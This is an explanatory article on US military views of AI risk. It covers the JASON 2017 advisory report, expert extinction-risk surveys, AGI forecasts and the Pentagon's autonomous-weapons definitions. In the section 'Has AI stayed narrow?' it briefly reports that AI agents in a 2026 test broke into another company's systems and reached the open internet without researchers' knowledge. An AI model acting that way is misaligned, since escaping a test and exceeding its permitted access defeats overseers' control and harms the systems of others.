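# Does the US military see AI as an existential threat? Doctrine, autonomous weapons and the fear of killer robots

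## What people fear from military AI, and who speaks for the US military

Military artificial intelligence ranges from programs that predict when an aircraft part will fail to weapons that find a target with little human help. The US Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects in progress, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a radio station's account of a congressional audit. An older worry that machines might one day threaten humanity underlies the debate over such projects. In January 2017, Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* seemed to settle the question.

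The scientists in the headline belonged to JASON, an independent group that advises the US government on science and technology. They had written that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. ITPro ran an even blunter headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. A reader of either article could conclude that the US military had looked into the danger and found none. Whether that is right depends on which danger the reader means and who speaks for the military.

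### Three fears in one word

In the film *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer turns on its makers, starts a nuclear war and sends out machines to kill the survivors. The title has become shorthand for military AI in general, and people use it for three fears that rest on quite different assumptions. The first is that machines will turn on humanity, the second is that weapons will kill the wrong people and nobody will answer for it, and the third is that AI will speed up a crisis until it becomes a major war before anyone has had time to think.

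People easily confuse these fears. The Motherboard article's opening paragraph, for example, gives drones, "seen by the public as killer robots", as an example of an existential threat to humanity. A drone strike that kills the wrong family is horrific and possibly criminal, but it does not threaten humanity's survival.

Many people hold one of these fears without the others. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard in 2017 that he agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. But he called the issue of autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that can pick and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on) "crucial", and wanted a treaty before they spread to terrorists. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also raised concerns that don't depend on machines having intentions when he wrote to the Pentagon about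 its rules for such weapons. He asked how it would protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths so that the United States would lose access to foreign bases.

The fear of a machine revolt can also appear largely on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting work on AI that could lead to human extinction, while people keep access to "current, safe AI applications". The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of such an outcome. Scher and colleagues also worry about misuse and geopolitical instability, but they want to stop AI from reaching a certain level of capability, whether or not anyone puts it in a weapon.

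*Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, an article on Military.com, rejects the idea that the US military is building a self-aware superintelligence. It warns instead that "speed plus scale" can erode human judgment, as recommendations arrive faster and people under time pressure get used to approving them. KJZZ reports a further fear, held by AI researchers and international organisations, that wars could escalate quickly.

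JASON's point that human-like AI was a long way off applies only to the fear of an AI revolt. Even without general intelligence, a weapon can mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a warning system can rush a president into a decision.

### The terms

US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. President Trump adopted this definition for military and intelligence work in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The definition covers a maintenance scheduler as well as a program that recognises tanks, and it assumes that humans set the objectives.

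Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that humans do. JASON's 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, described AGI as a research area that seeks machines able to perform any task a human might do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that publicised the report, JASON's description also included a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals and behave with purpose. This addition matters because a machine could conceivably do most human intellectual work without having aims of its own. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists some definitions that use an economic test, such as $100 billion in profits, instead of abilities. The claim that AGI is far away may therefore be true under one definition and false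 under another.

An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. People discussing defence often use the phrase more loosely, for a danger to one country's survival. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) stays close to the strict definition in its Global Risk Program, which studies threats that could "permanently cripple or destroy humanity". These include nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and collision with a large object from space. So AI that helped start a nuclear war could meet the strict definition even if machines never rebelled.

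Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. It is a failure of what the White House memorandum calls controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It can happen at any scale. If a gun keeps firing after its crew has hit the off switch, the crew has lost control of it, but the gun stops when it runs out of ammunition. An AGI that nobody could switch off might have no such limit.

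People in this field also sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, sets out the scheme:

| Position of the human | What the human does | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects the target or group of targets | Attacks only what the human selected |
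| On the loop | Watches, and can halt the attack | Selects and attacks targets unless a human stops it |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more | Selects and attacks targets by itself |

The labels describe the person's role and give little indication of how clever the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, but it belongs in the top row because a person chose the target. The labels also leave out how long the person has to decide. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* points out that when a system flags a threat in milliseconds and an operator has seconds to respond, the system has already framed the choice. An operator who is in the loop may therefore have little influence on the decision.

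### Who speaks for the US military

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News obtained the text and reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that a new chapter on the future raises the possibility that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked for comment, a Pentagon official said the department makes sure a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements are compatible, since the chapter looks ahead and the official was describing the present, but a journalist could quote either one as the Pentagon's view and give readers a very different impression.

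The department's name is unsettled. In September 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that introduced "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense. Only Congress can change the legal name, as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon's DoD Pushes for $125M Rebrand to Department of War* explains, and the Pentagon asked it to do so in April 2026. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill with the change in July, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November, and the Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its future as uncertain after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. For now, "Secretary of War" and "Secretary of Defense" refer to the same official, and "the Pentagon" means the department under either title.

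With so many voices, it helps to know which of them can make anyone do anything. In rough order of authority:

1. A statute binds the president and the department until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The recent statutes on autonomous weapons that the Congressional Research Service lists mostly demand information: notice to Congress within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's policy on them, notice of any waiver, and a yearly report through 2029 on which ones the department has approved and deployed.
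2. A presidential memorandum binds the secretary and the agencies, within the law, until a president withdraws it. In the memorandum of June 2026 Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and also rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI.
3. A department directive binds the armed services and the department's offices. The policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is of this kind. Its senior-level review is compulsory for the weapons it covers, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.
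4. Joint doctrine guides commanders of all the services in how they plan and fight, and they may depart from it when circumstances demand.
5. A secretary's memorandum orders the department's staff to do something, within the powers and money the secretary already has.
6. Officials' speeches and press statements bind nobody, though they signal what the leadership wants.
7. Commissioned advice binds nobody, including the office that paid for it.
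8. Essays by serving and retired officers bind nobody and normally represent only their authors.

How a secretary's memorandum ranks against doctrine is debatable. A secretary outranks the officers who write doctrine and could order them to rewrite it, but memoranda tend to be narrow, and some have less force than they appear to. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that the president has to establish the command, and that Congress may have to act before it gets the budget and buying powers Hegseth has in mind.

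An earlier memorandum, from 2021, set out six tenets for the responsible use of AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the congressional audit, told reporters that "it's not a department instruction", only something the department had signalled should happen. Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, KJZZ reports.

The 2017 report that produced the headlines is seventh on this list. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first drew attention to it, told Motherboard that JASON's reports are "purely advisory" and do not set policy, though officials value them highly and they are often influential. Other advisers reached a nearly opposite conclusion the same year. In a study for the director of the US intelligence community's research agency, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan judged it speculative but plausible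 that general AI poses "a potentially existential threat to humanity", as the Washington Times (2017) reported. The government commissioned both studies, so neither can be assumed to be its opinion. Some commissioned reports include a disclaimer about this. TIME found one on the first page of a later study of AI risk for the State Department, which said that the recommendations did not reflect the views of the department or the government.

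The lower entries are still useful. A directive sets out what engineers should build and test, so it is rather poor evidence of what generals believe. A speech or an officer's essay may be better evidence of that, as long as readers don't treat it as an order.

### The argument in five premises

The case for not treating AI as an existential threat is scattered across documents of very different rank. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

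1. Weapons with autonomy have no will of their own. They act on rules and sensor readings, and JASON wrote that existing ones were not even "a small step" towards machines that set their own goals, in the passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes.
2. Humans remain responsible for the use of force. The new targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tool they use, according to Bloomberg News.
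3. The real danger from these weapons is malfunction. JASON warned that neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, fail in ways that people have little intuition about and that engineers have little established practice for handling.
4. Rival powers are the greater danger. Trump wrote in the June memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and officials have told Congress's researchers and others that the United States may have to build fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.
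5. AGI is remote. JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI in 2017, in a line that ITPro quotes.

The claims that weapons have no will and that AGI is remote both answer the fear of a machine revolt, but the first depends partly on the second. JASON defined AGI partly by its capacity for goals and purposes. If AGI in that sense arrived and somebody put it in charge of weapons, the claim that weapons have no will would no longer hold. The answer to the fear of revolt therefore depends largely on a judgment about the state of research in 2017.

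Human responsibility and the danger of malfunction both concern weapons that kill the wrong people. The argument here is that weapons will sometimes go wrong but a commander will answer for it, which concedes much of the fear. These claims are in some tension, because it is hard to hold a commander fully accountable for a failure that even the weapon's designers could not have foreseen.

None of the five premises directly addresses the fear of a war that moves too fast. The premise about rivals may even strengthen that fear. If each side hands more decisions to machines because the other does, both will have less time to think in a crisis.

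## The 2017 advisory report that called fears of AI uninformed

JASON's remark about "uninformed" fears comes from the introduction to a technical survey. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored the study in 2016, and JASON delivered it in January 2017 as report JSR-16-Task-003. Most of its roughly 70 pages explain neural networks to readers with a technical background but no training in computer science. One chapter covers computer chips, and an appendix works through the calculus used to train a network.

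### What the Pentagon asked for

The office that commissioned the study thought of AGI as something it might want, and its request had little to do with danger. In the statement of work, which JASON printed as an appendix, the sponsor described robots that did well in narrow, tidy settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. To get more versatile machines, the sponsor wrote, "we must develop the science base" for AGI.

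JASON answered "Generally speaking, no" when asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that would let a machine acquire knowledge in a general way. AI was still advancing one domain at a time. Deep learning worked in a few large, uncertain, open settings that require reasoning and planning, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. JASON also found that scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that users would trust, though it saw promise in machines that keep track of their users' goals.

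Only the last question, whether engineers could verify that AI systems do what people want, touched on safety. It cited the January 2015 open letter on AI, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed. JASON replied that the methods for verifying this were immature, and it repeated this warning about reliability throughout the report.

Nobody asked JASON to estimate the chance that AI would destroy humanity, and it didn't offer an estimate. Its argument against fearing AI as an existential threat takes up about a page of background.

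### The argument and the advice

The argument on that page is roughly that fears of extinction concern AGI, while AI's recent progress had been in specific tasks. AI had advanced very fast since about 2010, mainly thanks to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers that learn from huge collections of examples. A network trained on enough labelled photographs of animals can name the animal in a new photograph. Recognising speech and playing Go are also specific tasks. AGI was a small research area, more famous than successful, and JASON saw no sign that the boom in deep learning was about to change this. JASON therefore concluded that the fears did not match the direction of the field, and said that most computer scientists thought them uninformed.

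JASON made six recommendations, none of which mentions existential risk. One follows directly from this argument: the Pentagon's spending on AGI "should be modest", while using AI to help people do their jobs was "much more promising" and deserved significant support. The other five were to follow and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, to turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, to save and label military data, to give researchers shared computing power, and to look for uses of special chips in small devices.

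### Did most computer scientists agree?

JASON relied on a quotation from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, and cited no poll. AI100's panel of prominent researchers had "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", but it looked ahead only to 2030. A fear can be well informed even if the thing feared is not imminent, so the quotation supports a weaker claim than the one JASON made.

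Müller and Bostrom had already polled AI experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They described a field in which some people worried about superintelligent AI and others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. These estimates suggest that AI experts took the prospect seriously, though they don't show how many respondents were afraid of it.

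The best series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. It ran the first in 2016, the year of JASON's briefings, and reused almost all of the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

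AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the danger at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of disaster thinks it unlikely but would probably not call the fear uninformed.

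These figures may be skewed by who chose to respond. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%) and used 1,580 of them in the analysis. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. *Views on AI Existential Risk* gives an extreme example of self-selection, in which people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% before it began. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to.

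Some critics object to who runs the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI Impacts to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on extinction because they think it draws attention away from other problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, conceded that this criticism was hard to prevent, but pointed out that she had written up the counterarguments to worrying about AI.

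The strongest evidence on JASON's side comes from a survey that asked researchers about their worries without suggesting any particular danger. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes how more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries were asked "What worries you most about AI?" Most did not name existential threats. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put a 10% chance on catastrophe some day and still worry more about something that is happening now.

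Open letters show only that serious people disagree. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". JASON credits a 1986 paper by Hinton and two colleagues as the origin of the modern way to train neural networks. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 people, including academics and company founders, had signed a letter stating that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity".

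Newspapers also quote figures for much smaller disasters as if they were about extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years unless developers add safeguards. In that study, $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

On balance, JASON's sentence would be wrong as a description of AI researchers today. It is harder to tell whether it was wrong in 2017, because "computer scientists" is a much larger group than people who publish at AI conferences, and nobody seems to have polled the larger group.

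### Has AI stayed narrow?

An earlier prediction about AI gave JASON good reason for caution. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through moves very fast, the New York Times suggested that a computer victory at Go would show that machines were "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo won at Go in 2016 using neural networks and a great deal of search, but without any general understanding. The Verge, in *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat are 'uninformed'* (2017), noted that an average chess player would easily beat AlphaGo at chess.

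JASON partly noticed a weakness in this reasoning. It found that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes". If every achievement stops counting as a sign of AGI once a machine has managed it, people can truthfully keep reporting no signs of AGI until it arrives.

The report includes one example that works as a test, a picture of people around an accordion player with the question, "Will person B put some money into Person C's tip bag?" No machine in 2016 could answer or discuss this. But JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between such a question and what networks could already do, and thought a large enough collection of human activities might one day enable a deep learning system to discuss it plausibly.

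That is more or less what happened. Anyone can now show a commercial chatbot a photograph like this and discuss what the bystander will do next, and the same chatbot can translate a letter or find a bug in code. The underlying technology is still deep learning, trained on far more data. JASON's claim that progress was "domain specific" no longer describes the leading systems, and its guess that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly" looks like the weakest forecast in the report.

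In 2026 these systems also began to do things that their makers had not intended. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr (2026) published in Greek describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in July, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had coordinated to reach the open internet. This does not show that they had lasting goals of their own, which is what JASON meant by AGI, but it required far more ability than naming the animal in a photograph.

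People disagree about whether any of this amounts to AGI. In September OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has a commercial interest in the claim, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training. By that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups must overlap, so some respondents apparently expect the breakthrough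 soon.

People who still expect AGI to take decades have substantial reasons. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists things that researchers think current models do poorly, such as planning over the long term, generalising beyond their training data, learning continuously, and dealing with the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is among those who think AI will have to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. JASON similarly predicted that deep learning would become one building block in hybrid systems.

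The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median arrival date for AGI of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. People working in national security who were surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) expected AGI much sooner, with a median best guess of 2032.

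The AI Impacts surveys show how much depends on the question. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when every occupation would be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results up to 2023, and Portfolio those for 2024:

| Year of survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
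|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see what would keep them out of any occupation for another half-century. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ so much. People can cite the same survey to say that AI researchers expect human-level machines either around 2042 or around 2098.

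The researchers of 2016, whose views JASON was trying to convey, expected slower progress than researchers do now. In 2016 the answer to the question about tasks was 2061, or 45 years away. By the end of 2024, eight years later, it was 18 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* points out that experts have no track record on AGI itself, so the new dates may be wrong too, but the direction of change is clearer.

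### A small field with a big reputation

JASON described AGI as a small part of one branch of AI research, with a visibility "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". It took part of its definition of AGI from Wikipedia and, in a footnote, repeated Wikipedia's comment that AGI is important to science fiction writers and futurists.

The description was probably fair at the time, but a field's size is a poor guide to its prospects. JASON's own report offers a counterexample in neural networks, which were "long a backwater of AI" before they came to dominate it. The group admitted that nobody can be certain a neglected area will not revive.

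AGI has since become more central to AI research. In 2021 AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* still classed every leading application as narrow, but reported that many researchers were pursuing more general systems. Tom Dietterich briefed JASON in 2016 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. A panel of the same society gave AGI its own chapter in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research.

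This makes the advice to keep AGI spending modest look odd in hindsight, although it may not have mattered much. JASON also found that only large organisations with plenty of data and processors could still do cutting-edge research. Companies went on to build the general-purpose models, and the Pentagon became a customer. In September 2026 its chief technology officer told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from a single supplier, Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. JASON had treated helping people and building general intelligence as separate research programmes, but the same models now serve both.

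### Does "not soon" mean "not dangerous"?

Even if JASON was right about the pace of research, it wouldn't follow that the fears were uninformed. JASON quotes Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's description of AI as "our biggest existential threat". Neither quotation includes a date. Both are about what AI might eventually do, but JASON answered them with an observation about what researchers were doing in 2016.

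The chance of a catastrophe from AGI by a given year is roughly the chance that AGI has arrived by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes catastrophically wrong. JASON addressed only the first number, and only for the near future. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a nine in ten chance of AGI by 2075. If we assume, purely for illustration, that AGI has a one in twenty chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by 2075 is roughly 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. So a person can believe that AGI is decades away and still worry about it. A later date gives people more time to prepare, but whether they have enough depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe, which JASON did not discuss.

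Three months earlier, the White House had made a similar forecast but drawn a different conclusion. Its October 2016 report held that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", as Slator, a news site for the translation industry, noted. But it also recommended research on long-term capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed", according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

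JASON's position has some merit. The sponsor wanted to know where to put research money, and a forecast of progress is the right tool for that. Safety work on machines that nobody can yet describe might also turn out to be useless once somebody builds them. An engineer in 2016 who prepared for an AGI made of hand-written rules would have prepared for the wrong thing. These are decent reasons to spend little on the problem for a while, provided that someone keeps checking whether the forecast still holds, but they are weaker reasons to tell people that there is nothing to fear.

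JASON also assumed that only AGI could be an existential threat. The Future of Life Institute disagreed in a statement to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, published in *'We Have a Problem'* (2017). The institute said that designers would make AI weapons very hard to switch off so that enemies couldn't disable them, and that people could then lose control of the weapons even if the AI was narrow. The institute was describing mass casualties, not the end of humanity, but JASON's argument about AGI doesn't address this concern.

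### What JASON heard and what it didn't

JASON said that it looked only at unclassified basic research and that the Pentagon did not brief it on any systems in development. Its report lists 17 presentations over three days in June and July 2016. University scientists gave nine of them, government officials and scientists gave seven, and Peter Norvig of Google gave one. Nobody from DeepMind or OpenAI, which were already openly pursuing AGI, is on the list. Several of the talks were about general intelligence, including one on its prospects by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor known for his warnings about advanced AI. JASON said the speakers were not responsible for its conclusions.

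Motherboard raised the possibility that the military had a secret AGI programme far ahead of anything in public. Andrew Owen Martin, an analyst who agreed with JASON, didn't think so, and compared the idea of AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon. His claim was much bolder than JASON's, because the group had never written that AGI was impossible. As far as the public record shows, Martin was right that there was no secret programme, and the progress JASON failed to foresee came from companies.

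### How the advice became the military's view

Steven Aftergood covered the report in his newsletter, Secrecy News, on 11 January 2017, under the title *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*. His summary was careful, but he added his own comment that a revolt of robots "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". JASON had not gone that far, and had even said that AGI's importance to the Pentagon would be self-evident if the field ever advanced significantly.

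Motherboard picked up the story about a week later, and other outlets followed. The claim grew stronger as it travelled, and the people behind it grew more official:

| Source | Whose view it is | What they think |
|---|---|---|
| JASON | "Most computer scientists" | The claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed" |
| Motherboard, headline | "Elite scientists" | AI "won't threaten humanity" |
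| ITPro, headline | "US scientists" | They "rule out AI as a threat to humanity" |
| The Verge | "The judgements the military actually relies on" | Things are "a little more sober" than the fear of a Terminator |
| Sputnik | "A US Department of Defense report" | Perceived existential threats are "uninformed" |

The articles were mostly more careful than their most quotable lines. Motherboard mentioned that the briefings were unclassified and included Max Tegmark's disagreement about autonomous weapons. The Verge said it wasn't clear whether the Pentagon would follow the advice. Anyone who read only the headlines would have missed this, and would not have learned that JASON was reporting what it believed to be other people's opinion.

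The Defense Department commented in a statement that Motherboard added to its article on 23 January. A spokesperson said that JASON's insights "complement DoD's internal assessments" and that officials consider its recommendations when they decide which research and future programmes to fund. The spokesperson did not mention existential threats.

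## Two meanings of autonomy in weapons

JASON answered the fear of a machine revolt in two ways: it forecast that AGI was remote, and it looked at machines that armed forces were already testing or using. Its examples were an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, a 130-foot unmanned ship for following quiet submarines, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun. JASON accepted that all three had some autonomy, but denied that they brought machines any closer to having aims of their own.

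### Will and rules

JASON argued that the word "autonomy" has two meanings. One is "freedom of will or action", which people have and an AGI would have too. The other is the ability to follow a set of rules, perhaps complicated ones, in response to sensor data, as in the word "automatic". A thermostat has autonomy only in the second sense. It turns on the heating when the room gets cold, and adding more sensors and rules would not give it free will.

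JASON thought the Pentagon might be unintentionally adding to the public's confusion by calling its weapons autonomous. People already mixed up the armed drones of the day, which JASON described as fully under human command, with imagined killer robots that humans could barely control. The Federation of American Scientists agreed in its summary of the report, describing existing systems as more "automated" than genuinely autonomous. The Pentagon kept the word when it reissued its policy in 2023, and its definitions don't involve a machine having a will of its own.

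### Who selects the target

The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, groups weapons in much the same way as the loop labels but uses different names. A weapon with a person in the loop is semi-autonomous. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated is autonomous. This second category includes "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which have a person on the loop who can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

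Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on how intelligent the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

Two smaller definitions matter a lot in difficult cases. A "specific target group" has to be something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, and "all tanks of this model" is too general. An "operator" is a person, so a computer program that chooses a target does not count as one.

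### The definitions applied

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described a radar-homing missile to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). A pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. After a certain distance, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch, so nobody could stop it if the radar turned out to be on top of a school. The missile is still semi-autonomous because the pilot picked the target. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

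The Harpy, an Israeli munition that also attacks radars, counts as autonomous. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Harpy-class munitions among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The closely related Harop needs no exact intelligence before launch, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*. It searches an area for radar signals, chooses a source and attacks it. A weapon used this way is autonomous because "any enemy radar in this area" is a class of targets. It may be no more sophisticated than the pilot's missile, and the main difference is whether the person who launched it had a particular radar in mind.

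The Phalanx is a large rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. When there are too many missiles for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the gun detects, tracks and fires by itself. It can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament. The automatic mode makes the Phalanx an autonomous weapon, and an operator-supervised one as long as the crew can stop it. It is still autonomous when the crew fires it manually, because the directive counts any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous.

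The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with supervised autonomous modes for attacks that come too fast for people to respond.

The SGR-A1 is harder to classify because little information about it is public. According to JASON, whose source was Wikipedia, the gun can ask a person for a spoken password and, if it doesn't recognise the answer, fire rubber bullets or lethal ammunition. JASON's description leaves open whether a soldier has to approve the shot. The gun is autonomous if it can fire without approval, since it then picks out the person to shoot, and semi-autonomous if a soldier has to confirm each target, even though the equipment is the same in both cases.

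Drones that lose their radio link raise a similar problem. Jamming is constant in Ukraine, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a drone called Bumblebee that completes its attack alone after a person has selected the target. Bumblebee is semi-autonomous for the same reason as the pilot's missile. It would be autonomous if it were built to look for a new target after losing its link. But suppose the selected tank drives off and the drone hits an identical one nearby. No operator selected the second tank, and an observer on the ground couldn't tell whether the drone was an autonomous weapon or a semi-autonomous one that had made a mistake.

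Small Wars Journal (2026) makes the same distinction about a reported Ukrainian test. Drones that flew without a constant human link were already fairly common by then. The test was reportedly new because the drones had authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

A language-model agent that reads intelligence reports, compares them with satellite pictures and gives an officer a list of buildings to strike may not be a weapon. The directive applies only to weapon systems. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that software that recommends targets is not a weapon system. They write that people decide whether to accept the recommendations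 and then pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons. Even if the Pentagon treated the agent as part of a weapon, identifying and ranking possible targets would be semi-autonomous functions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the draft text in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons would not cover this kind of software either.

### Odd and disputed answers

The directive applies its definition of autonomous weapons inconsistently, because it excludes land mines. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has left, which seems to count as engaging a target without further intervention. There may be good reasons to regulate mines separately, but the exclusion means that administrative convenience partly determines which weapons are classed as autonomous.

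Britain and the United States have also disagreed about whether the Phalanx, a gun both navies use, is autonomous. Watts points out that British doctrine, since withdrawn, called it "automated", the word JASON would have preferred. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Britain's 2011 definition reserved autonomy for machines that could understand "higher level intent", which is much closer to JASON's idea of autonomy as will.

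Noah Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July article on the legal site Just Security, that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning. He complained that people confuse the directive's categories with one another and with newer phrases such as "agentic warfare". He wanted to update the definitions and keep their basic structure. But Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the directive's rewrite had left key terms ambiguous and made some of the definitions worse.

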